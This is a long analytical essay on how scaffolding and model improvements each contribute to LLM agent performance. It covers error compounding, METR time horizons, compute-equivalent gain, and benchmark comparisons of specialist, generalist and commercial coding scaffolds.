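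Some mistakes are permanent, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything in the outside world. The agent could easily have redone a bad search, but it couldn't unsend the message. Repeated failures can also stretch a job from twenty operations to eighty.

The formula can also be too optimistic because it assumes that mistakes are independent, when one can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model tested,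 the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

They then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model's past replies contained, the worse it did on turn 100. Larger models did better with a long, error-free history, but they still tended to follow wrong answers with more wrong answers. A scaffold that appends every result to the prompt also keeps the model's failures there, which may help explain the loops of 2023.

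The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) showed that a version of the simple formula, with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need, fit METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance on a two-hour task, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 50 seconds. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. METR's human testers seemed to hold up better as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant risk would predict only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours.) People may recover from mistakes better, or the pattern may come from averaging strong and weak testers together.

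Ord has since withdrawn the idea that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reports that agents do better than the earlier model predicted on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Recovery from mistakes could produce this pattern, but so could a mixture of easy and hard tasks, even if the risk within each task never changed, so METR's success curves alone can't show how well agents recover.

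### What changed from late 2024

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched many of its results. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding puzzles. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), called this the major new stage of training in 2025. He wrote that models learned by themselves to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they worked out an answer.

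This training addresses the weakness of the early agents. A model that has learned only to continue text may continue a series of failures with another failure. Under reinforcement learning, the model earns nothing for repeating a failed action but can still earn the full reward if it detects the mistake and changes course.

Sinha and colleagues found evidence for this in their addition task. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did just as well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They also tested how many additions a model could do in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't do even four, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, did over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. These tests used no tools or agent scaffold, so the differences came from the models and the reasoning they did before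 answering.

Some remedies that a scaffold could supply helped less. Asking a model to check its own answers didn't fully stop earlier errors from causing new ones, and taking a majority vote among several attempts only slightly increased the number of steps it could complete. Removing old turns from the prompt did help models without reasoning training. Adding up numbers is very different from running a software project, and a short program would do the sums perfectly. But Sinha and colleagues also saw past errors cause new ones in more realistic tests of household tasks, research questions and online shopping.

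METR's own work suggests that similar changes mattered on longer tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read a sample of failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
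| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Loops had almost disappeared, about a year and a half after Mowshowitz called them easy to fix. The rise in early abandonment is harder to interpret, because o1 had solved many of the easier tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Kwa and colleagues tracked whole agents over time, so changes to the scaffold may also have helped. They attributed the overall rise in time horizons mainly to greater reliability, adapting to mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use.

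All four agents in the 2023 test could already run shell commands, but later models were better at using tools correctly and at the right time. *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026), a post on the blog Probably Dance, gives the examples of searching the web for an unknown fact and writing a small Python program to do arithmetic. Laboratories also began to apply reinforcement learning to long sequences of tool calls, the kind of training that helped the small model in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

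Context windows also grew, from 8,192 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 to 128,000 in Llama 3.1. According to Probably Dance, this was mostly because developers had learned how to stretch an existing method of encoding the positions of words. A big window was not enough to make an agent work, since the Claude agent in METR's 2023 test already had one of about 100,000 tokens and still failed most of its tasks. It probably mattered more that models learned to use a long history accurately. In the addition task, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns, provided that the history contained no mistakes.

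Some of the old faults remain. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, describes agents that lose track of the objective, reread files and repeat failed tool calls as a conversation gets longer. It also identifies a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent commits to a wrong result late in a task and cannot recover. Some of the research it covers dates from 2025, so the newest models may have these problems less often.

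### Herd's review of his own forecast

In April 2023, Seth Herd argued that scaffolds would quickly turn language models into capable agents. Around the end of 2024, he wrote that progress had been a bit slower than he expected. He gave two main reasons, and added that the field had been more enthusiastic about building better models than better agents.

The first reason was that step-by-step reasoning didn't work as well by default as Herd had expected. People rarely write down all their deliberate thinking, so a model trained on ordinary text sees too little of it to learn the skill. Models needed special training, as in o1 and R1, to make up for this. The addition experiments and the near-disappearance of loops both support this explanation. It also poses a problem for his original argument, which relied on extra calls to the same model to supply the missing self-control. Earlier in 2024,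 Herd had cited a paper in which researchers at DeepMind and in academia concluded that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning. In his reading, many reports of successful self-correction came from flawed experiments that gave the model several guesses.

Herd's second reason was that agents couldn't read web pages very well without vision. He had heard from people building agents that the code of modern pages was so messy that it confused models. Developers spent their time working around this until newer agents, such as Claude with computer use and DeepMind's Mariner, could look at an image of the page. Another participant in the 2024 debate was very skeptical, arguing that most of the important content on a page is text and that models handle the underlying code well enough to write it.

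METR's test partly supports Herd. At least six of the 36 failures involved trouble with browsing, including several loops. But other agents failed because they didn't save a key file, start a scheduling service or debug a wallet program, and better vision would not have helped with any of that. Poor vision probably explains part of the delay for shopping and research assistants, but much less of it for coding agents.

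The claim about enthusiasm is difficult to test. Many startups were trying to build agents by the middle of 2024, with underwhelming results, so neglect can't be the whole explanation. Concentrating on models was also not obviously a mistake. Herd himself made a good forecast in 2024, when he worried that laboratories would use reinforcement learning to build planning and reasoning into models before anyone got scaffolds to do the job. This worried him because he thought scaffolded agents would be easier to align.

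### The GPT-5 test

By mid-2024, people on LessWrong were citing AutoGPT's failure in a broader argument about whether language models could reason in unfamiliar situations. François Chollet, who designed the ARC visual puzzles, held that language models could only match patterns from their training data and that making them larger would not change this. The post that opened the debate said the most plausible explanation for the weak agents was that models had difficulty with planning and novelty. Douglas and Bricken's view implied instead that the models were merely too unreliable.

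One participant thought too much scaffolding could hide the problem, and compared it to the Egyptian army in the 1973 war. Exhaustive drill let its units fight as though they had competent officers, until events went beyond what they had rehearsed.

The post suggested testing this with GPT-5. If GPT-4 was only slightly too weak for this sort of scaffold, the same sort should work much better with GPT-5. Otherwise, the failures should continue.

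Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest software tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take a person about an hour. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so agents had become useful by that standard. The prediction that agents would keep failing was wrong, and this counts against the idea that language models had some fixed inability to carry out plans.

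It is less clear that GPT-4 was only slightly too weak. OpenAI's o3, released a few months before GPT-5, already had a horizon of around 110 minutes, so GPT-5 added less than half an hour. Much of the improvement had come earlier, from models trained to reason. GPT-5 had this training and GPT-4 did not, so GPT-5 was more than the larger GPT-4 that was natural to imagine in 2024. Without that training, GPT-4 may have been far too weak.

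The comparison was also not well controlled, because METR adjusts its scaffold to suit each model and developers of commercial agents rewrote theirs many times between 2023 and 2025. A proper test would run GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the same AutoGPT-style loop on the same tasks.

Even then, a success for GPT-5 would not show that the scaffold was the cause. GPT-5 needs a scaffold to edit a file or run a test, but GPT-4 had one too. If the scaffold stays the same and the result changes, the difference must come from the model itself or from its better use of the scaffold. To credit the scaffold, someone would have to measure how much GPT-4 improves in one designed in 2026.

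## How can a scaffold's contribution be compared with that of a better model?

Suppose someone ran GPT-4 in a scaffold designed in 2026, and its score on a benchmark rose by ten percentage points. To judge whether that was a lot, we would need to know what it takes to get the same ten points from a better model. Some researchers have made this comparison by converting the improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Others have compared how much it costs to reach the same accuracy with different systems.

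### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the conversion into compute. They were studying post-training enhancements, meaning any techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They wanted a common unit because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a programming test may be very different achievements. They calculate their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

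1. Measure the score, p, of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score, q, of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute it would take to train a model that reaches q without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that, on this test, the enhancement helps as much as training with five times the compute.

One of their examples concerns mathematics problems. A model writes many candidate solutions, and a second model, called a verifier, picks the one most likely to be correct. Developers had usually trained verifiers on whether the final answer was right. Training the verifier on human judgements of every step instead raised the score by about 8 points. With the ordinary verifier, moving to a model with roughly 200 times the training compute raised the score from 52% to 72%. Davidson and colleagues assumed that each tenfold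 increase in compute adds the same number of points. If 20 points are worth a factor of 200, then 8 points are worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

So the step-by-step judgements had a compute-equivalent gain of about 8.

Published results often include too few models for even this crude calculation, so many of the estimates are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant gain, although it had a translation tool.

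### The 2023 estimates for scaffolding

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and many were above 20. But those figures cover fine-tuning, prompting and tool use as well as scaffolding, and the evidence on scaffolding was much thinner:

| Scaffold | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS | HumanEval (short programming problems) | More than 10 | About 80 times as much |
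| LATS | HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | About 400, very uncertain | No estimate |
| Tree of Thoughts | Number puzzles, crosswords, creative writing | Not enough data | About 100 times as much |
| Parsel | Harder programming problems | Not enough data | No estimate |

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) has the model try several actions, score each one using test results and its own judgement, and continue from the most promising. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, but common estimates are that GPT-4 used ten times as much as GPT-3.5. By that measure, LATS improved GPT-3.5's score by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

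The figure of 400 is much less reliable. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, and LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct, a simpler scaffold. If ten times as much compute adds 15 points, then adding 39 points takes 10^(39/15), or about 400, times as much. If the two models had been 20 points apart, the same method would have given about 90.

Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out the cost of running the system. Under the usual rule for efficient training, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about three times as large, so each answer would cost perhaps three times as much. With LATS, each answer cost about 80 times as much. The scaffold is clearly the better choice for someone who needs a few answers and can't train a model, but it might not be for a company that has to answer a million questions.

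These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2023 they were rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from other papers, whose authors may have chosen tests that favored their methods. The gains were also specific to particular tasks. An enhancement with a gain of 5 on programming problems may not help with anything else, whereas training with five times the compute tends to improve a model at almost everything.

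The choice of comparison models matters too. For chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, Davidson and colleagues first estimated gains of 9 or more on several tests. That estimate used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. Its extra compute had therefore bought less improvement than it could have, which made the prompting look better. Using another family of models and less mathematical tests, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven datasets. (The method broke down on the eighth, where the larger model did worse than the smaller one.)

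The ratio is also meaningless for agent tasks that require editing files or browsing the web, because a bare model couldn't do them with any amount of training compute, so there is no C′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing different agent scaffolds on the same benchmark instead, but in 2023 there was little data for that.

### Price at equal accuracy

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the first 21,730 runs from a leaderboard based at Princeton University. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. Most benchmarks had a specialist scaffold, designed for that kind of task. The team also built a generalist scaffold, which used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark and had the model act by writing Python code.

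Kapoor and colleagues compared specialist and generalist scaffolds using the same models. The specialist was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. But the generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. When a specialist scores higher and costs more, the extra spending alone may explain the higher score, so it helps to compare prices at the same level of accuracy.

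Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Just a Wrapper?*, using the leaderboard's data on 18 models and about eight benchmarks. For each scaffold, they plotted the best accuracy any model achieved at each price. In the strongest cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so they equate a factor of 100 with roughly two years of model progress. They call their work a first pass, and had Claude Opus do the data analysis under their direction.

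Two scaffolds may reach the same accuracy with different models, so the models may account for part of any difference in cost. On *ScienceAgentBench*, a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 12.75% in the specialist scaffold for $0.19, while OpenAI's o3 scored 9.80% in the generalist scaffold for $31.08, about 160 times as much. But o3's tokens cost 20 times as much as Gemini's, so everything else, including the scaffold, accounts for a factor of only about 8. Kapoor and colleagues' example of a ninefold difference in cost has the same problem, because it compares GPT-5 in one web-browsing scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 in another.

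Comparisons that keep the model fixed are more informative. The leaderboard's entry for *o4-mini Low (April 2025)*, a small OpenAI model set to reason briefly, includes these:

| Benchmark | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode | 9.23% for $1.74 | 6.15% for $165.90 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 27.45% for $3.95 | 19.61% for $77.32 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 17.78% for $31.79 | 15.56% for $22.50 |
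| GAIA | 47.88% for $80.80 | 58.18% for $73.26 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 54.00% for $259.20 | 6.00% for $87.03 |

The first row shows that cost can differ by a factor of nearly 100 with a single model. The specialist in that row, the Zero Shot Agent, does little more than ask the model for the code, so the saving came from removing most of the scaffold. *SciCode* has only 65 main problems, and the scores correspond to six problems solved against four, in one run each. The leaderboard's prices also ignore discounts for repeated text, which makes scaffolds that resend a long history look more expensive than they would be in practice.

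The ScienceAgentBench row is better evidence for specialist scaffolds. The specialist scaffold for that benchmark has the model run its code, read the errors and try again, and it was more accurate and about 20 times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern for all the models they compared on ScienceAgentBench. On GAIA, which tests web research and reasoning, switching to the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

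I would be careful with the comparison to two years of progress, because replacing a wasteful scaffold saves money only once, while new models have kept lowering the price year after year. The cost ratio between a bad scaffold and a good one could also be almost arbitrarily large, since there is no limit to how much money a bad scaffold can waste.

### Do scaffolds explain more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues' most striking claim is that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. They started with an equation that predicts accuracy from only the benchmark and the price of the run:

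logit(accuracy) = benchmark effect + b × log(price).

The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The equation had an adjusted R² of 0.519, which means it explained about 52% of the variation, after a penalty for the number of terms. Adding a separate effect for each model raised this figure, but adding one for each scaffold instead raised it more. Adding both sets one after the other, in either order, gave similar results.

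Because the equation controls for price, this result is about value for money. It does not mean that changing the scaffold usually affects accuracy more than changing the model. Suppose a model scores 20% in two scaffolds, but the run costs $5 in one and $500 in the other. The scaffolds are equally accurate, but the equation predicts a higher score for the $500 run, so the second scaffold appears much worse. Now suppose a better model scores 30% and costs ten times as much to run. The equation can attribute some of that improvement to the higher price, which leaves less to attribute to the model.

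Scaffold effects are also hard to separate from benchmark effects because most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which is why Gundlach and colleagues put the benchmark effects in first. The comparison is still uneven, because the effect for the ScienceAgentBench specialist only has to fit results on ScienceAgentBench, while a model's effect has to fit its results on every benchmark. If a model is good at programming and bad at browsing, its single effect can capture only the average, so this method probably understates how much models matter.

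*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine of the leaderboard's benchmarks, each of which had only two or three scaffolds. It estimated how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of model and scaffold combinations scored at least 0.935 on every benchmark, but rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited number of extra tasks would raise the scores for model rankings by at most about 0.1, because the uncertainty comes largely from having tried so few scaffolds. This supports Gundlach and colleagues' warning that a leaderboard can depend heavily on its scaffold. On GAIA, there was only a 58% chance that two models would keep the same order if the scaffold was switched. But two or three scaffolds per benchmark are too few to say much about scaffolds in general.

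Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested the broader claim on 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, without taking price into account. He estimated how much of the variation in agents' ability came from the model, the scaffold, and how well the two suited each other:

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Particular pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All SWE-bench Verified runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Runs where models and scaffolds overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
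| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, their effects can't be separated. The second row uses only the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. Because this sample is small, the margin of error for the scaffold's share is wide, from 2% to 39%. Results were similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with several attempts at each.

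*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment, in which three models each attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a task was solved, the scaffold 0.3%, and the task's difficulty 32%. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three. So for these two models, token use differed by at most about twofold among competent scaffolds, far less than a hundredfold.

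Other evidence favours the scaffold. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the scaffold around the model HY4 raised its score by 11.0 points out of 100, while replacing a weaker model with HY4 in a fixed scaffold raised the score by only 5.1 or 6.0. The models in these comparisons were fairly close in ability, though, and replacing one from 2023 would presumably have made a much bigger difference. The range of models also affects the variance figures. Bulut's runs cover models from October 2023 to September 2026, while the dated models in the Princeton leaderboard's CORE-Bench results all came out in 2025. A wider range of models increases the share of variance explained by the model, and a few very bad scaffolds increase the share explained by the scaffold, so neither share is a general fact about scaffolding.

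### The choice of baseline

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results are relative to one generalist scaffold. They write that many of the other scaffolds would have looked amazing compared with a baseline that didn't allow tool calls.

On some tasks the generalist was a very weak baseline. In the leaderboard's results for *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, o3 fixed 46% of the bugs on the short SWE-bench test in the specialist scaffold and none in the generalist, where the run cost $585.71. The results for *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)* are similar, with 44% in the specialist and 2% in the generalist. The models could fix many of these bugs, so something about the generalist was stopping them. The generalist did better on other tasks, and Claude Opus 4 used it to get the top score in the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* results, 64.85%.

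A large gap can also come from faults that have little to do with good design. Kapoor and colleagues examined runs on three benchmarks and found that roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Errors can also raise a specialist scaffold's score. One scaffold for airline customer service included real benchmark questions among its worked examples. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the scaffold from their analysis.

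*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the gaps on the short SWE-bench test as evidence that scaffolds can matter more than models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each scored 34 points lower with the generalist scaffold than with the specialist one, and o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower. These gaps are a good reason to report which scaffold an evaluation used, but they don't measure what sophisticated scaffolding adds. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold of about 100 lines behind the Bash Only leaderboard, and 77.6% in OpenHands, which is far more elaborate. The elaborate scaffold therefore added less than one point over a good simple baseline, although Opus 4.5 is also stronger than most of the models in the other comparison.

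If a model scores 5% in a poor scaffold and 50% in a good one, the 45-point gap shows how much the poor scaffold lowered the model's score. The gap would be the same whether the best possible scaffold scored 51% or 95%. Fixing a bug in the poor scaffold could also shrink the gap to 10 points without making the good scaffold any worse.

A small gap between two scaffolds also doesn't prove that a better scaffold would add little. On the leaderboard, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* scored 33% on CORE-Bench Hard in the generalist scaffold and 42% in CORE-Agent, the specialist one. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the model scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in a scaffold that used Claude Code, and 95% after the leaderboard's team corrected errors in the grading. The run also cost about half as much as the one in CORE-Agent.

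The team wasn't sure why, but Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but held back a stronger one. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and only 42% in Claude Code, so the 36-point improvement depended on the particular combination of model and scaffold. A developer who chose between the two scaffolds by testing Opus 4.1 would have picked the worse one for Opus 4.5.

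Gundlach and colleagues say they don't have enough data over time to show whether scaffolds have been improving or how much further they could go. They think scaffolds will probably remain important or become more so, but that developers may soon converge on the best available designs and make little progress after that. Scores on some benchmarks are now too high to measure much further improvement. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in mini-SWE-agent, so a better scaffold could add at most three points.

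## Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

Claude Opus 5's near-perfect score with mini-SWE-agent suggests that the strongest models need little scaffolding to fix ordinary bugs. People disagree about what such results imply.

One view is that scaffolds will matter less as models improve. A weak model needs a scaffold to make it plan, check its work and stop repeating itself, but a stronger model does much of this unprompted. Developers can also train a model on long runs of tool use, building habits into its weights that once came from a scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) relates this idea to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which emphasises general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation.

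The other view is that better models get more out of elaborate scaffolds. A subagent is useful only if the main agent can describe the job clearly and judge the result, and a weak model may not be able to do either. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare complex scaffolds to "capability amplifiers" on difficult software projects, because only fairly capable models could use them reliably.

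Both effects could occur at once. A model might stop needing reminders to run the tests around the time it becomes able to manage a team of subagents. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to run models of different strengths in the same scaffolds, and most such experiments date from 2026.

### Shrinking gains on bug fixes

Hu and colleagues began with the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which has results for the same Claude models in mini-SWE-agent and in several other scaffolds. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives each gain as a share of the tasks the model failed in mini-SWE-agent.

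| Scaffold | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 13.60 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 5.47 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 9.60 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 4.07 | 12% |
| "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 10.40 | 22% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 7.47 | 21% |
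| "Tools" | Claude 4 Opus | 67.60% | 5.60 | 17% |

Every scaffold added fewer points with the stronger models, partly because a better model leaves fewer failures to fix. This explains almost all of the drop in the "Tools" scaffold's gain from 10.4 to 7.5 points, since it removed nearly the same share of failures for both Sonnet models. OpenHands not only added fewer points with the stronger models but also removed a smaller share of their failures. The decline continues in Guo and colleagues' scores for Claude Opus 4.5, where OpenHands removed only about 3% of the remaining failures.

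Leaderboard entries come from different teams and dates, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full coding product, on 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. With the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped R1, helped V3 and V3.1 more, and led by only 34.3% to 33.7% with V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suspect a threshold effect, in which a model must be good enough to use the complex scaffold but can do without it once it improves further.

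A lead of 2.67 points is only eight of the 300 tasks, and V4-Pro's lead is only two tasks. If the scaffolds gave different outcomes on a fifth of the tasks, each gap would have a standard error of about 2.6 points (√(0.2/300)), so the narrowing among the Qwen models could be due to chance. The difference in token use is clearer. Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest Qwen model, used about 770,000 prompt tokens per task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 million in OpenCode, but scored nearly the same in both.

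The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found signs of a similar convergence. The institute, a government body that tests AI systems, used SWE-bench to compare the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agent anyone had built. The gap was largest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For a long time, even a new generation of models in the minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap appeared to narrow in the most recent results, but the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum, or scaffold developers hadn't yet adapted to the newest models.

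Part of the earlier gap may also have come from poor baselines. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, June 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, concluded that the scaffold mattered as much as the model on this benchmark. GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless, a deliberately narrow scaffold. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. But some models often failed in Epoch AI's tests because they couldn't call the tools it provided, and those failures are weak evidence about the value of a sophisticated design.

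In a later post, Epoch AI reported that switching scaffolds made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and wrote that scaffolds had an especially large effect on weaker models. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. The upgraded scaffold is a simple loop with a shell and two file-editing tools.

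By September 2026, a minimal scaffold sometimes outperformed the model developers' own coding products. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. However, the minimal scaffold cost two to three times as much per task. With Opus 4.8, it cost $1.92 and ran for more than nine minutes, compared with $0.67 and two minutes for Claude Code. The products might have matched its scores if they had run as long.

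### Building whole programs

Hu and colleagues got the opposite result on larger tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent can run an existing program and must write a new one from scratch that behaves the same way. This often takes tens of thousands of lines of code, whereas a typical repair changes a few functions. On a sample of 70 tasks, OpenCode gave weaker models no extra advantage, and only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently benefited from it. The pattern was similar on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 open-ended jobs that use existing code repositories, with the benefit starting at Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1.

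Hu and colleagues tested which parts produced the benefit by adding them to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and running the strongest model from each family on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. They called the version with every part NanoHarness. With mini-SWE-agent alone, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14.

| Change from mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
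| Add structured file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Add task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Add context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| Add all parts (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| Switch to OpenCode | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Switch to Claude Code | +9.45 | +7.62 |

The structured tools let the model read, write, edit and find files without composing shell commands. The task-specific subagents study the original program's behaviour, compare it with the new program's, and review the work before submission. Subagents with general roles, such as architecture design and test generation, lowered both models' scores. A written task list and loadable instructions for jobs such as debugging helped slightly, and the instructions were more useful to DeepSeek-V4-Pro than to the other model.

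Context compression probably hurt because a long project depends on details that a summary leaves out, such as an exact output format. Compression cut prompt tokens by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek. It also cut the number of steps by 41% and 62%, so the agents may have lost points partly by stopping too early.

The individual runs help explain why the right subagents worked. When Qwen3.7-Max used mini-SWE-agent to recreate jq, a tool for processing data files, it ran the original 133 times without discovering its main functions and passed 25% of the hidden tests. With NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On the calendar program calcurse, it made the opposite mistake with mini-SWE-agent, running the original only three times before starting to write, and passed 62%. With NanoHarness, it ran the original 45 times first and passed 75%.

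These subagents contain a person's knowledge of how to approach this kind of task, which the models evidently didn't supply themselves. But Hu and colleagues tested the parts with only the two strongest models, so the experiment cannot show whether weaker models would benefit more or less from them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment with four open-weight models in which planning improved the accuracy of weaker models and mainly saved money for stronger ones. But on ProgramBench, planning raised Qwen3.7-Max's prompt tokens by 21%.

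The same models gained much more from OpenCode on ProgramBench than on repairs, and there are at least two possible explanations. Writing a whole program requires more organisation than making a repair. Repairs are also a popular target for AI companies, and Hu and colleagues point out that the models may have had special training for them. The benchmarks differ in both respects, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

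The experiment's limits may also have favoured OpenCode. To save money, Hu and colleagues allowed 300 steps on ProgramBench instead of the usual 1,000. Qwen3.7-Max made about one tool call per step in mini-SWE-agent but nearly two per step in OpenCode on the repair tasks, so the same step cap can allow more actions in OpenCode. The average Qwen run took only 104 steps, but the cap could still have affected the longest runs. All ten models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made a scaffold's structure more valuable than in normal use.

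### Commercial agents against METR's scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex produce longer time horizons than test scaffolds do. One might expect them to, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more engineering into these products than most researchers put into a test scaffold. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold. In Triframe, one subagent gives advice before each action, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Codex is simpler than Triframe and closer to a loop like ReAct.

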